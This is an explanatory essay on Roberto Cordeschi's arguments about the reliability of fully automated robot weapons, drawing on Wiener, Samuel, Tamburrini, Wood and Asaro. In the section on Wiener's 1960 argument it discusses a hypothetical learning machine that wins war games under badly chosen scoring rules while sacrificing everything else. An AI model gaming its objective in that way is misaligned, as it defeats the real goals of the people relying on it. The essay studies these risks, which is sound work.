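# Roberto Cordeschi on reliability and automatic decision-making in robot weapons

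## Cordeschi, Wiener and the first debates on self-directing weapons

Roberto Cordeschi (1946–2014) was an Italian historian and philosopher of cybernetics and artificial intelligence. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Late in his career, Cordeschi wrote about military robots, particularly the consequences of leaving the decision to attack entirely to a machine. In a 2013 article in the journal *AI and Society*, he doubted that anyone could show such a weapon to be reliable. But the philosopher Peter Asaro, who replied to the article, reports that Cordeschi also thought a ban unworkable.

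Gozzano (2015), in *Philosophy of Science in Italy*, counts Cordeschi among the most important followers of Vittorio Somenzi, a physicist turned philosopher in Rome. Somenzi held that science consists of procedures and of interventions on the things it studies, and he was early to see that artificial intelligence and the neurosciences mattered to philosophy. Cordeschi's best-known book, *The Discovery of the Artificial* (2002), is a history of behaviour, mind and machines before and after cybernetics. The machines it describes are tests of theories. For example, a psychologist who thinks that a simple mechanism accounts for a piece of animal behaviour can check by building the mechanism and watching it. If it behaves as the animal does, the mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, although the animal may still work in some other way. Cordeschi likewise read the early programs of artificial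 intelligence as theories of human cognition.

Weapons are a small part of this output. Cilia (2016), in *Roberto Cordeschi. Biographical note and list of publications*, lists more than ninety items, three of which have military machines in their titles. The earliest is a paper with the Naples philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, first given as a talk in Pavia in 2004. Cordeschi and Tamburrini (2005), in *Intelligent machines and warfare*, reviewed the history of self-directing devices, which led them to worry about how much people can know about a machine that learns. A chapter in Italian followed in 2011, "Autonomia delle macchine: dalla cibernetica alla robotica bellica" ("The autonomy of machines: from cybernetics to military robotics"). The last was the 2013 article "Automatic decision-making and reliability in robotic system". Cordeschi also had a long-standing interest in Wiener, having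 co-written a portrait of him in 1991 and an essay on his idea of the information society in 2009.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Cordeschi called such weapons "robot weapons", and by autonomy he meant the full automation of a robotic system's decision processes. Neither definition implies that the machine has a will of its own.

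Weapons differ in how much they leave for people to do. When a gun battery's radar and computer detect an approaching object and classify it as hostile, the computer may propose an attack and wait for an operator's approval before firing. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the gun fires by default, but the operator has a few seconds to call off the attack. With the human "out of the loop", the operator switches on the battery and has no further part in what it does. If an operator who could approve or interrupt an attack does nothing, whether from fatigue, confusion or lack of time, the battery shoots unless it needs approval. On the definition above, a weapon that an operator can only interrupt is already autonomous, because it needs no further human action even though it permits some.

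Not all governments draw the line there. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross requires only that a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Netherlands adds the condition that nobody can stop the attack after launch. China's 2018 definition is narrower still, requiring that the device be impossible to terminate, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. France described fully autonomous weapons as systems that did not yet exist. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a government can renounce weapons defined in this way and continue building the ones it is already developing. Disagreements over a ban are therefore partly about which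 weapons count as autonomous.

Reliability and predictability also matter for Cordeschi's question. Reliability is how consistently a system does what people intend it to do, for a stated task and under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do in a given situation. A system can be predictable but unreliable, like a gun that always jams in the cold, or reliable but unpredictable, like a chess program that wins nearly every game with moves nobody foresaw.

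### From tropisms to torpedoes

Cordeschi and Tamburrini begin their history with biology. A tropism here means a movement steered by an outside stimulus, as when a moth turns towards a lamp. The physiologist Jacques Loeb thought such movements underlay animal behaviour in general. In 1912 two American specialists in radio control, John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner, produced a machine that moved in a similar way. Oudeyer (2010), in *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences*, describes it as an electric wheeled robot that turned towards light sources and tracked them. The "electric dog", as people called it, caused a stir in the American press. According to *a cybernetic zoo*, an online collection of early robots, it had two selenium cells for eyes and was inspired by Loeb. Selenium conducts electricity better in light, so a lamp off to one side affected one cell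 more than the other, and the machine could use the difference to steer.

Biologists could treat the dog as a material model of a tropism. It pursued a lamp without any inner purpose, which suggested that an insect might do the same. Engineers saw it as a guidance system. Hammond was developing a steerable torpedo with similar apparatus, which would home in on an enemy ship's searchlight when the ship turned it on the torpedo. The idea of such "intelligent" torpedoes attracted military interest during the First World War. But because the device responds to light, it could also steer toward a lighthouse or a friendly vessel's lamp, and so fail as a weapon against enemy ships even when its light-following mechanism worked perfectly.

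By the Second World War, theory and military research had become much more closely linked, and pioneers of cybernetics were helping to develop goal-seeking devices. The standard example is Wiener's anti-aircraft work, to which Bynum traces cybernetics in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be. Wiener's predictor was to extrapolate statistically from the track observed so far and correct the estimate as new observations came in. That correction is an instance of feedback, the use of information about results to adjust the next action. Unlike the electric dog, which reacted to the light in front of it, the predictor relied on a record of the past, and its forecast was good only as long as the pilot kept flying in the same way.

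Ideas continued to pass between biology and weapons research after the war. From 1949, the neurologist Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" to help explain the behaviour of organisms. According to *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, he remarked that they could be adapted into a better self-directing missile. Wiener, by contrast, decided to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity and to tell everyone about the dangers of the new developments, as he explains in autobiographical passages quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017).

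### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener gave a lecture on automation and learning machines in Chicago in December 1959, and an adapted version appeared in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore intervene at any time to change its course.

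Wiener took his evidence from game-playing machines. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest total. Opponents find its play rigid. A learning machine occasionally stops to review past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning rather than losing, and continues with those. The programmer supplies the factors and the method of adjustment, and the machine derives the weights from the games. Wiener reported that checkers machines of this kind were markedly better than their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Their tactics and the detailed weighting of their strategy could be quite unforeseen. He concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

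The same machines played the endgame poorly because they used one strategy throughout the game, and a strategy suited to a crowded board worked badly when few pieces remained. Wiener treated this as a technical defect that a second round of learning could fix. It is also an early, harmless example of a learned policy that performs well in some conditions and poorly in others.

Wiener next argued that a machine's speed can make human criticism come too late. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. He compared them to a driver who perceives a wall only after hitting it. He also argued that the power to turn a machine off is useless to someone who doesn't know it needs stopping, because human action depends on feedback. A patient with ataxia, for example, has sound muscles but cannot stand because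 the brain no longer receives information about the body's position. The same problem applies to a weapon that an operator can interrupt but whose actions need no approval. If the weapon acts faster than the operator can take in the situation, the operator cannot use the veto effectively.

Wiener also warned that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives exactly that sum as consolation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener thought automation, like the magic in such tales, would grant requests literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started,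 he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose in it is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear "push-button" war, where automata that do not learn were probably already in use. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, the way a checkers machine learns from games people have played, because fighting enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. The techniques of such a war also change so fast that the experience would be out of date by the time anyone had gathered it. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, and someone has to write the rules for deciding who has won. If those rules do not match what the country really wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins under the rules and sacrifices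 everything else, including national survival.

The bottle factory example involves no learning, and a fast machine with fixed rules can outrun its operator just as well as one that learns. When a machine learns, however, its makers can no longer find a bad policy by reading what they wrote, because the policy formed during play. The machine in the war-game example does well at precisely the task it has, without rebelling or breaking down. Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, and he warned against assuming that rushing ahead with new powers is always for the better. He did not call for a ban on learning machines.

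### Samuel's rebuttal

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program that Wiener had in mind, answered him in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel states that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He says that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from an infrequent malfunction. Any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

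Samuel's reply to Wiener is partly right. Wiener did write of the "tactical intentions" of a machine's operations, and he compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, so readers could take him to be predicting a revolt. Samuel's reply also rightly keeps responsibility with people, since a commander cannot blame the weapon if the intentions are the programmer's.

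But Samuel was writing about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener worried mainly about whether anyone can foresee it, so both can be right. Every weight in the checkers program followed from rules that Samuel wrote, yet the program beat him with play he had not planned. Surprises arise in what he called "subsidiary intentions", because a person can know every rule without having worked out what the rules lead to. Machines are also just as fast whether or not they have a will. The war-game example is stronger if Samuel is right, because a machine that does only what its instructions entail will pursue a badly chosen score to the end. Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, but the failure Wiener feared is not a malfunction, and an engineer who counted only breakdowns would rate the war-game machine as highly reliable.

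Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 essay in which Wiener had been far calmer about automation than he later became. Samuel attributed that calm partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always remain severely limited, and pointed out that they had since done very well in fields Wiener had thought beyond them. He described the later Wiener as almost paranoid about automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. This is a fair enough assessment of Wiener as a forecaster, but it is weak evidence about learning machines in command of weapons, because the general benefits of computing up to 1981 are a poor guide to a use that hardly anyone had tried.

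Cordeschi and Tamburrini sided with Wiener, defending the part of his argument that Samuel's reply does not refute. Their 2005 paper argues from the limits of what people can know about a machine that learns from examples, and this argument does not depend on machines having wills.

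## Why testing cannot fully predict a learning robot

A machine that learns from examples gets its behaviour by generalising from a finite set of past cases. To make a program that recognises tanks, for instance, engineers might collect several thousand pictures, label each one "tank" or "not a tank", and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. The adjusted numbers serve as the rule, in place of a written description of a tank, and the engineers hope that the rule also works on pictures outside the collection.

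Cordeschi and Tamburrini added to Wiener's warning about learning machines in two ways. They analysed more recent methods of learning from examples, and they considered ceteris paribus conditions, the provisos of "other things being equal" under which a model's prediction holds. A model may predict that a robot will steer around obstacles, for example, provided that the floor is dry, the sensors are clean and nothing else unusual happens. Their summary of the paper names these two steps but doesn't list premises. The version below is therefore a reconstruction, which draws on later work that Tamburrini co-wrote:

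1. A machine that learns from examples gets its rule of behaviour from a finite number of cases.
2. Many different rules fit those cases about equally well and disagree about others, so the cases do not guarantee that the machine will handle the next one correctly.
3. Anyone who predicts the machine's behaviour from its test results must therefore assume that new cases will resemble the old ones in every respect that matters.
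4. Nobody can list all those respects in advance, and war tends to change them.
5. Good test results therefore do not justify full confidence in the machine in the field.

The fourth premise is the most conjectural part of this reading of Cordeschi and Tamburrini, because their summary mentions adaptive behaviour in general, not battlefields. The conclusion rules out only full confidence. Tests may still justify a good deal of confidence, and they certainly expose many bad designs.

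### From test cases to new cases

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), who cite the 2005 paper, give the fullest support for the first three premises in *Learning robots and human responsibility*. They asked whether a manufacturer could guarantee in a learning robot's manual that the robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions, because they were trying to work out who should answer for the harm such a robot does.

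The best hope for a guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a mathematical theory of which problems a machine can learn to any desired accuracy with a reasonable amount of computing. Suppose someone chooses a tolerable error ε, say 1%, and a tolerable risk δ of exceeding it, say 5%. If the problem is PAC-learnable, a machine given enough randomly drawn examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, learn a rule that is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of cases. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same probability distribution as the examples.

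Marino and Tamburrini doubt that manufacturers can make much use of this. Some simple-looking problems are provably not PAC-learnable. Their example, from a 1988 paper by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, is learning a rule of the form "either A and B, or C and D", where each letter stands for a feature that is present or absent. This result applies only to a learner that has to give its answer in that same form. The theory also assumes that the rules available to the machine include close approximations of the correct one. But if the task is to recognise tigers in photographs, nobody can write down the correct rule, so nobody can check whether the machine can come close to it. The theory further assumes that every example is labelled correctly, which is often unrealistic.

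Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only how often the machine goes wrong. Marino and Tamburrini point out that the rare errors may be disastrous. A recognition program that is wrong once in a thousand cases might mistake a tank for a lorry or an ambulance for a tank, and both errors count equally in the theory.

Most engineers rely on a test instead of a theorem. They set aside some examples during training, then test the machine on them. If it does as well as it did on the training examples, they take this as evidence that it will do well on cases nobody has collected. However, the machine may have overfitted, meaning that its rule matches accidental features of the data and does worse across the whole range of cases than another rule that fits the training examples no better. Marino and Tamburrini quote a textbook report of an experiment on ID3, a method that learns a branching series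 of questions. Overfitting cut its accuracy by 10–25% on most of five tasks with noisy data.

A separate test set catches some overfitting, but a machine can overfit the training and test data together. If all the pictures of tanks come from one training ground in summer, a rule that depends on dry grass will pass the test. The engineers therefore have to assume that their data are representative of the task. They can check this by collecting more pictures, but then they have to assume the larger collection is representative. *Learning robots interacting with humans*, a 2008 article by Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, applies the same reasoning to personal robots. Successful learning depends on background hypotheses that are themselves conjectures, and this limits how well people can predict and control the robot's behavior.

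### Conditions that change in war

Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor already depended on a ceteris paribus condition, which a pilot under fire could break by changing course. Experimenters can hold such conditions fixed in a laboratory but often not in the field, and they may not even know which conditions their results depended on.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives examples of circumstances that can make an autonomous weapon fail. Some civilian objects look like targets to the weapon's sensors. Opponents can jam its signals, feed it false ones or use civilians as shields. The weapon may also interact with other systems in ways that nobody intended, and its surroundings may change after launch.

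The circumstances that justified using force can also change after launch. If soldiers surrender before an autonomous weapon reaches them, it may still identify them and their location correctly, as it did in every trial, but attacking them would now be unlawful. UNIDIR therefore uses a definition of failure that includes unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors, so a system may keep running after it has failed.

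Engineers can test for any danger on such a list, but each entry covers an indefinite number of cases, and they learn little from a trial with one kind of decoy about how the weapon will respond to another. They could instead add a condition to their prediction, such as "if the enemy does not try to deceive the weapon". The prediction would then be more likely to be correct but hardly useful, because enemies do try to deceive weapons.

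### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are an illustration and are not Cordeschi's. Suppose that a weapon's recognition software goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. (A quick way to get the same bound is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

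The bound applies to the field only if field cases resemble test cases. Suppose 10% of field cases are of a kind the trials did not include, and the software fails on 5% of those. The overall failure rate can reach 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. Over 10,000 uses, that is up to 59 failures, when the testers would have expected no more than about 10.

More trials of the old kind would barely help. With 30,000 clean trials, the first term falls to 0.009%, but the total is still about 0.51%. If the original 3,000 trials had included 300 of the missing kind, the software would have failed about 15 times, and the testers would almost certainly have noticed. The testers in this example missed the problem because they did not know what to test, and they could not have learned it from their clean record.

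Risk also depends on how much harm a failure could do. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2016, the ethicist Wendell Wallach notes that people often measure risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. A failure rate of 0.59% might be tolerable in a machine that carries a gun and a few rounds of ammunition, but it would be far more alarming in one that can launch a ballistic missile.

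### Does the argument prove too much?

Philosophers have known since David Hume that no number of past cases guarantees the next one. This problem of induction affects every technology, so a bridge that has stood for a century may still fall tomorrow. It also affects soldiers, since their training consists of a finite number of cases and no officer can inspect the rules they have learned. If the lack of a guarantee were enough to condemn a weapon, armies could not use any technology or deploy any soldiers. Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that justifying the assumption that the data are representative seems as hard as justifying the inductive conclusions of human learners and scientists.

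If learning machines pose a special problem, it must therefore be one of degree. Part of the difference is what people know besides the test results. An engineer who has tested a steel beam under some loads can calculate how it will behave under others, because a well-confirmed theory of materials connects the two. Nobody has a comparable theory for the rule that a program has extracted from pictures of tanks. The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing what will result. As with Samuel's checkers program, engineers can know the process without knowing the result. The Red Cross regards reliability as a concern in all complex systems but predictability as a particular problem with autonomous ones.

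Opacity is only part of the answer, because armies rely on soldiers and dogs, which are also opaque. The presence of an enemy makes a larger difference. An enemy who discovers a weapon's weak point will create the cases that exploit it, whereas weather does not adapt to the weak points of a bridge. In the illustration above, if an enemy raised the share of untested cases from 10% to 50%, the failure rate could reach 2.55% with no change to the software.

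Such weak points can be very unlike human ones. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) connects the vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence with the difficulty of keeping autonomous weapons under human control. The title alludes to experiments in which researchers changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and a program then classified a school bus as an ostrich. A tester looking through those photographs would have had no reason to think the altered ones were a new kind of case.

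Older weapons can be tricked too, and pilots have long released flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles. But an enemy only has to deceive the software of an autonomous weapon, whereas when a person chooses the target, the enemy has to deceive that person as well as the device. A trick that works on one autonomous weapon will also probably work on every other weapon running the same version of the software, because they share the same weaknesses. Soldiers are less likely to all fall for the same trick, because they vary more and can warn each other.

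Testing is also difficult when a machine keeps learning after deployment. Wallach observes that each new task or strategy it learns can alter its behaviour, and that learning can even change how it processes information. The machine in use then differs somewhat from the one that was tested. Wallach concludes that retesting a constantly learning system is impossible. Testers could still examine a copy at intervals, but each result would start to go out of date as soon as learning resumed. An army can avoid this by switching off learning before deployment, but the weapon then cannot adapt, and the earlier problem of unrepresentative tests remains.

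The objection from induction therefore defeats the demand for proof that a weapon will never fail. It is much less effective against the claim that test results are weaker evidence for a learning weapon facing an enemy than for a beam or a rifle. But that claim does not show that soldiers would do better. A failure rate of 0.59% might well compare favourably with that of exhausted or frightened people, and the argument from learning includes no failure rate for either learning weapons or soldiers.

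### Reliable for which task and which user?

International humanitarian law requires states to test new weapons and attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Critics often say that autonomous weapons will not make this distinction reliably enough. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood replies that reliability is always relative to a task, a user and a setting. He concludes that unreliability in some settings is a reason to restrict how, when and where people use a weapon, but cannot support a blanket verdict on it.

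Even a rifle's chance of jamming depends on where it is used and who uses it. A rifle may jam less often in a temperate forest than in a tropical one, and less often in a swamp than in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make it unreliable within the hour. A trained marine who clears sand from the breech may get better results in a desert than a novice in a laboratory. Wood makes a similar point about predictability with a dog, whose owner can foresee behaviour that baffles a stranger. He holds that a weapon must be predictable to be reliable, but he doesn't mean that users must foresee its every move. A combat dog can be highly reliable even though nobody knows exactly what it is thinking.

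His most telling case is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of search and destroys it. Most such missiles cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires one into an area that contains both, it may well hit the civilian transmitter, as anyone who understood the missile would expect. If it does, Wood blames the commander for negligence.

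Wood is right that Cordeschi and Tamburrini's argument does not support a blanket verdict. If good results in one setting do not automatically carry over to another, bad results do not either. The argument is also weaker where people can limit the possible damage without predicting the machine's behavior in detail. Wood suggests that an army might permissibly send an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench if the system can operate only there and only for a short time. If no civilians are within its reach, nobody needs to foresee its every decision, although it might still attack soldiers who are trying to surrender.

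But his examples also show that his approach depends heavily on knowing a weapon's limits. The marine protects the rifle because everyone knows that sand jams it, and the commander is negligent because the missile is known not to distinguish civilian transmitters from military ones. A machine that has learned from examples may fail in conditions that neither its manufacturer nor its testers know to be dangerous. A commander cannot keep the weapon away from such conditions, and it would be harsh to call the commander negligent for failing to do so. Limits on use are therefore more convincing when they restrict the place, the time and the weapon's physical power, which people can check beforehand, than when they amount to an instruction to use the weapon only where it works.

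Wood also objects to comparing a machine's reliability directly with a soldier's. He argues that people using autonomous weapons should be compared with people using older ones, because every autonomous weapon needs a crew to maintain it, arm it and deal with faults and jamming. Better training can make the crew and weapon together more reliable even if the software stays the same. Cordeschi was less hopeful about this human contribution. According to Asaro (2016), in *Roberto Cordeschi on cybernetics and autonomous weapons*, Cordeschi's 2013 article treated the interaction between people and machines as intrinsically unreliable too.

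## Full automation, reliability and precaution: the 2013 article

Cordeschi's article "Automatic decision-making and reliability in robotic systems" examines the reliability of military robots that make all their own decisions. He chose military robots as a particularly critical case of autonomous robots in general. He states in his abstract that he does not intend to join the existing debate among roboticists, philosophers and lawyers about the ethics of these machines. He aims to show that full automation raises difficulties and paradoxes, especially when considered together with reliability. He adds that a strong precautionary principle does not easily answer them.

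According to Asaro, Cordeschi developed Wiener's 1960 warnings about unreliable machines, extended them to the interaction between people and machines, and concluded that a ban would not work. This report's description of the article is based only on Cordeschi's abstract and Asaro's summary. Neither sets out the premises one by one, so the steps connecting their claims are a reconstruction.

Because Cordeschi sets ethics aside, his question also arises for an army that has no moral objection to autonomous weapons and cares only about whether they hit the right targets. The objection that a machine should not decide to kill is separate, because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, takes a similar approach in *Autonomous weapons operational risk*. It leaves legal and moral responsibility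 to others and considers only what makes human control effective.

Cordeschi's definition of autonomy also covers weapons that do not learn, such as a gun battery whose decision processes are fully automated but follow fixed rules. The limits of testing a machine that learns from examples therefore apply to only some of the weapons he had in mind, whereas problems in how the crew and the machine interact can affect any of them.

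### When the supervisor is also unreliable

Wiener's point about speed already concerned the crew and machine together, since a competent operator and a machine that follows its program can still fail when they work together. According to Asaro, Cordeschi makes the broader claim that such interactions are inherently unreliable. This suggests that better training and clearer screens could reduce the problem but not remove it.

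The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described one source of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. The operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does. People are bad at watching for rare events, and an operator who seldom does a job by hand gradually loses the skill to do it in an emergency.

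*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, includes cases of crews misreading a system that was right and trusting one that was wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had tracked the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews did not correct it. Armies have had a long time to learn how to supervise such automation, which is older than many commentators suppose, as CNAS (2017) pointed out in a report on the Patriot.

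These failures make it hard to decide whether to have a supervisor. A fully autonomous weapon may fail in ways its makers did not foresee, so an army wants a person to watch it. But the person may also fail, perhaps partly because the machine is too fast to follow or so dependable that the person stops paying attention. This gives the army a reason to remove the supervisor, though nobody would then be left to catch the weapon's unforeseen failures.

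Cordeschi's abstract supports the worry about full automation, and Asaro's summary supports the claim that the interaction is unreliable. The step from that claim to removing the supervisor, and the return to the original problem, are reconstructions. Cordeschi wrote of "paradoxes" in the plural, so he may well have had other difficulties in mind too.

Invented figures can illustrate the problem. Suppose a weapon would attack the wrong target in 100 of 10,000 engagements, and a supervisor with a veto stops 90 of those attacks, leaving 10. Engineers then improve the software so that it would go wrong only 10 times. If the supervisor stayed as alert as before, one wrongful attack would remain. But the supervisor now sees a fault only once in 1,000 engagements, grows used to letting the weapon fire, and stops only 2 of the 10 attacks. Making the software ten times more reliable has therefore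 reduced wrongful attacks only from 10 to 8.

Suppose also that the supervisor mistakenly stops 1% of the correct attacks, or about 100. If the weapon shoots down incoming missiles, each of those mistakes could lead to deaths. An army might reasonably conclude from these figures that the supervisor does more harm than good, because removing the supervisor would add two wrongful attacks but allow about 100 more interceptions.

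The calculation changes if the weapon is used in conditions that its trials did not include. If its failure rate jumps to 5%, it will make 500 wrongful attacks in 10,000 engagements. Even an inattentive supervisor would probably notice the problem after the first few and switch the weapon off. So a supervisor who is nearly useless in normal conditions may still be very valuable when something unexpected happens. Trials will tend to miss this value because they mostly cover conditions that testers anticipated.

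This is strictly a dilemma rather than a paradox, because one of the two arrangements may be less bad, and an army could in principle compare them to find out which. Cordeschi's difficulty is serious because the comparison depends heavily on rare and unforeseen cases. The figures also show a limit to the claim that supervisors are unreliable, since a supervisor who can only veto attacks cannot directly cause a wrongful one. A commander who trusts the veto too much may still send the weapon where it should not go. The captain of the Vincennes had more power than such a supervisor, since he gave the order to fire.

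An army could instead let the machine recommend targets and require a person to approve each one. This would not be full automation, but a person who approves recommendations quickly and routinely may become as inattentive as one who watches for faults. Militaries now use decision-support systems of this kind alongside autonomous weapons. Tamburrini (2024), in *L'IA nell'azione bellica* ("AI in military action"), argues that human control can help avoid machine errors but is under increasing strain from developments in artificial intelligence.

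### Weak and strong precaution

When nobody can say how reliable a dangerous technology is, a natural response is to apply the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not specify which measures to take.

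A strong precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause grave harm until someone shows it to be safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this. Under the charter, an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead.

The strong version appears to forbid armies to use autonomous weapons, because they might cause grave harm and tests cannot fully establish how they will behave in war. Despite his doubts about reliability, Cordeschi says in his abstract that it is difficult to answer the paradoxes in this way, though he does not give his reasons there. Three difficulties seem likely.

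The first is the meaning of "safe". Armies buy weapons to do grave harm, so a safe weapon must be one that harms the right people and things. But if its makers have to prove that it will always do so, no weapon can meet that standard, because of the problem of induction.

The strong principle also cannot help an army decide whether to have a person supervise a weapon, which is the choice that the paradox makes hard. It forbids the weapon without a supervisor because the machine may fail, and with one because nobody can show that the supervisor and machine together are reliable.

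The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. A warship, for example, might have an automatic gun for shooting down missiles that skim the sea and give the crew perhaps a minute's warning. Switching the gun on risks hitting a friendly aircraft, and leaving it off risks letting a missile sink the ship. Nobody can show that either choice is safe, so the principle prohibits both.

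Defenders of precaution can answer with the consistency requirement that the philosopher Daniel Steel sets out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. Applying this requirement means asking whether forgoing a weapon carries a threat comparable to using it. Forgoing the ship's gun clearly might. But an army that forgoes a machine that hunts individual fighters through a city can usually fall back on soldiers and remotely operated weapons, which are dangerous in more familiar ways. A consistent principle might therefore allow the gun and forbid the machine.

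This answer keeps precaution from leading to paralysis, but it means judging particular weapons and settings case by case. It also requires estimates of how dangerous each alternative is, and the strong principle was attractive largely because it seemed to make such estimates unnecessary. Cordeschi's doubt is therefore well founded if the principle is meant to settle the whole question at once.

Cordeschi's doubt does not obviously extend to weak precaution. His abstract refers to "a strong formulation" of the principle, while Asaro, in the English summary printed in *Sommari/Abstracts* (2015), writes more generally that Cordeschi found the principle "wanting". A government could accept every objection above and still act before the evidence is complete, for instance by limiting where and for how long autonomous weapons may operate.

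### A ban that would not work

Asaro also reports that Cordeschi considered a ban "unworkable" ("impraticabile" in the Italian summary). Cordeschi's own abstract does not mention a ban. Asaro describes the discussion of precaution as a response to academics calling for a ban, including himself, so he had good reason to notice where Cordeschi disagreed with him.

A person can think a ban on a weapon is desirable but unworkable, wishing that nobody had the weapon while doubting that a treaty would stop anyone from building it. The weakness of the strong precautionary principle does not by itself show that a ban is unworkable. It removes one justification for a ban, but others may remain, and even a well-justified ban may be impossible to enforce.

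Neither summary gives Cordeschi's reasons for thinking a ban unworkable, but two obstacles are easy to see. Governments disagree over which weapons count as autonomous, and compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a tank that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software change could turn one into the other. Asaro recognises a version of this problem. *Ground war will be autonomous*, an Inverse article about remotely operated tanks, accompanies his remarks with the concern that someone could give a semi-autonomous weapon more autonomy with little oversight.

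Asaro credits the cybernetic approach of Cordeschi and Tamburrini with revealing how people might "tame" autonomous weapons through engineering. However, if interaction between people and machines is inherently unreliable, engineering can make the weapons tamer but not fully trustworthy. Cordeschi doubted both the weapons and the most obvious way of getting rid of them, a position that is uncomfortable but consistent.

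### Asaro's reply

Asaro's 25-page reply appeared in the Italian philosophy journal *Paradigmi* (issue 3, 2015). *Foreword* (Cilia and Tamburrini, 2015) introduces the issue, which also contains the list of Cordeschi's publications. Cordeschi had died the year before, and Asaro writes that he wishes he had had the chance to try to convince him.

Asaro, a committed opponent of these weapons, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental organisation. According to Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), his solution to the weapons' spread was "Ban them." In the reply, he challenges what Wiener and the early cyberneticians assumed about purpose and knowledge. He does not explain the challenge in his summary, but the works he cites make its likely direction fairly clear.

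One of them is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal. They held that an ordinary gun has no purpose of its own, because its owner can fire it at random, but that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that almost any behaviour would count as purposeful under this definition, and Asaro cites part of the exchange that followed. Cilia lists a 1987 paper by Cordeschi on the controversy over purpose and feedback in psychological theory.

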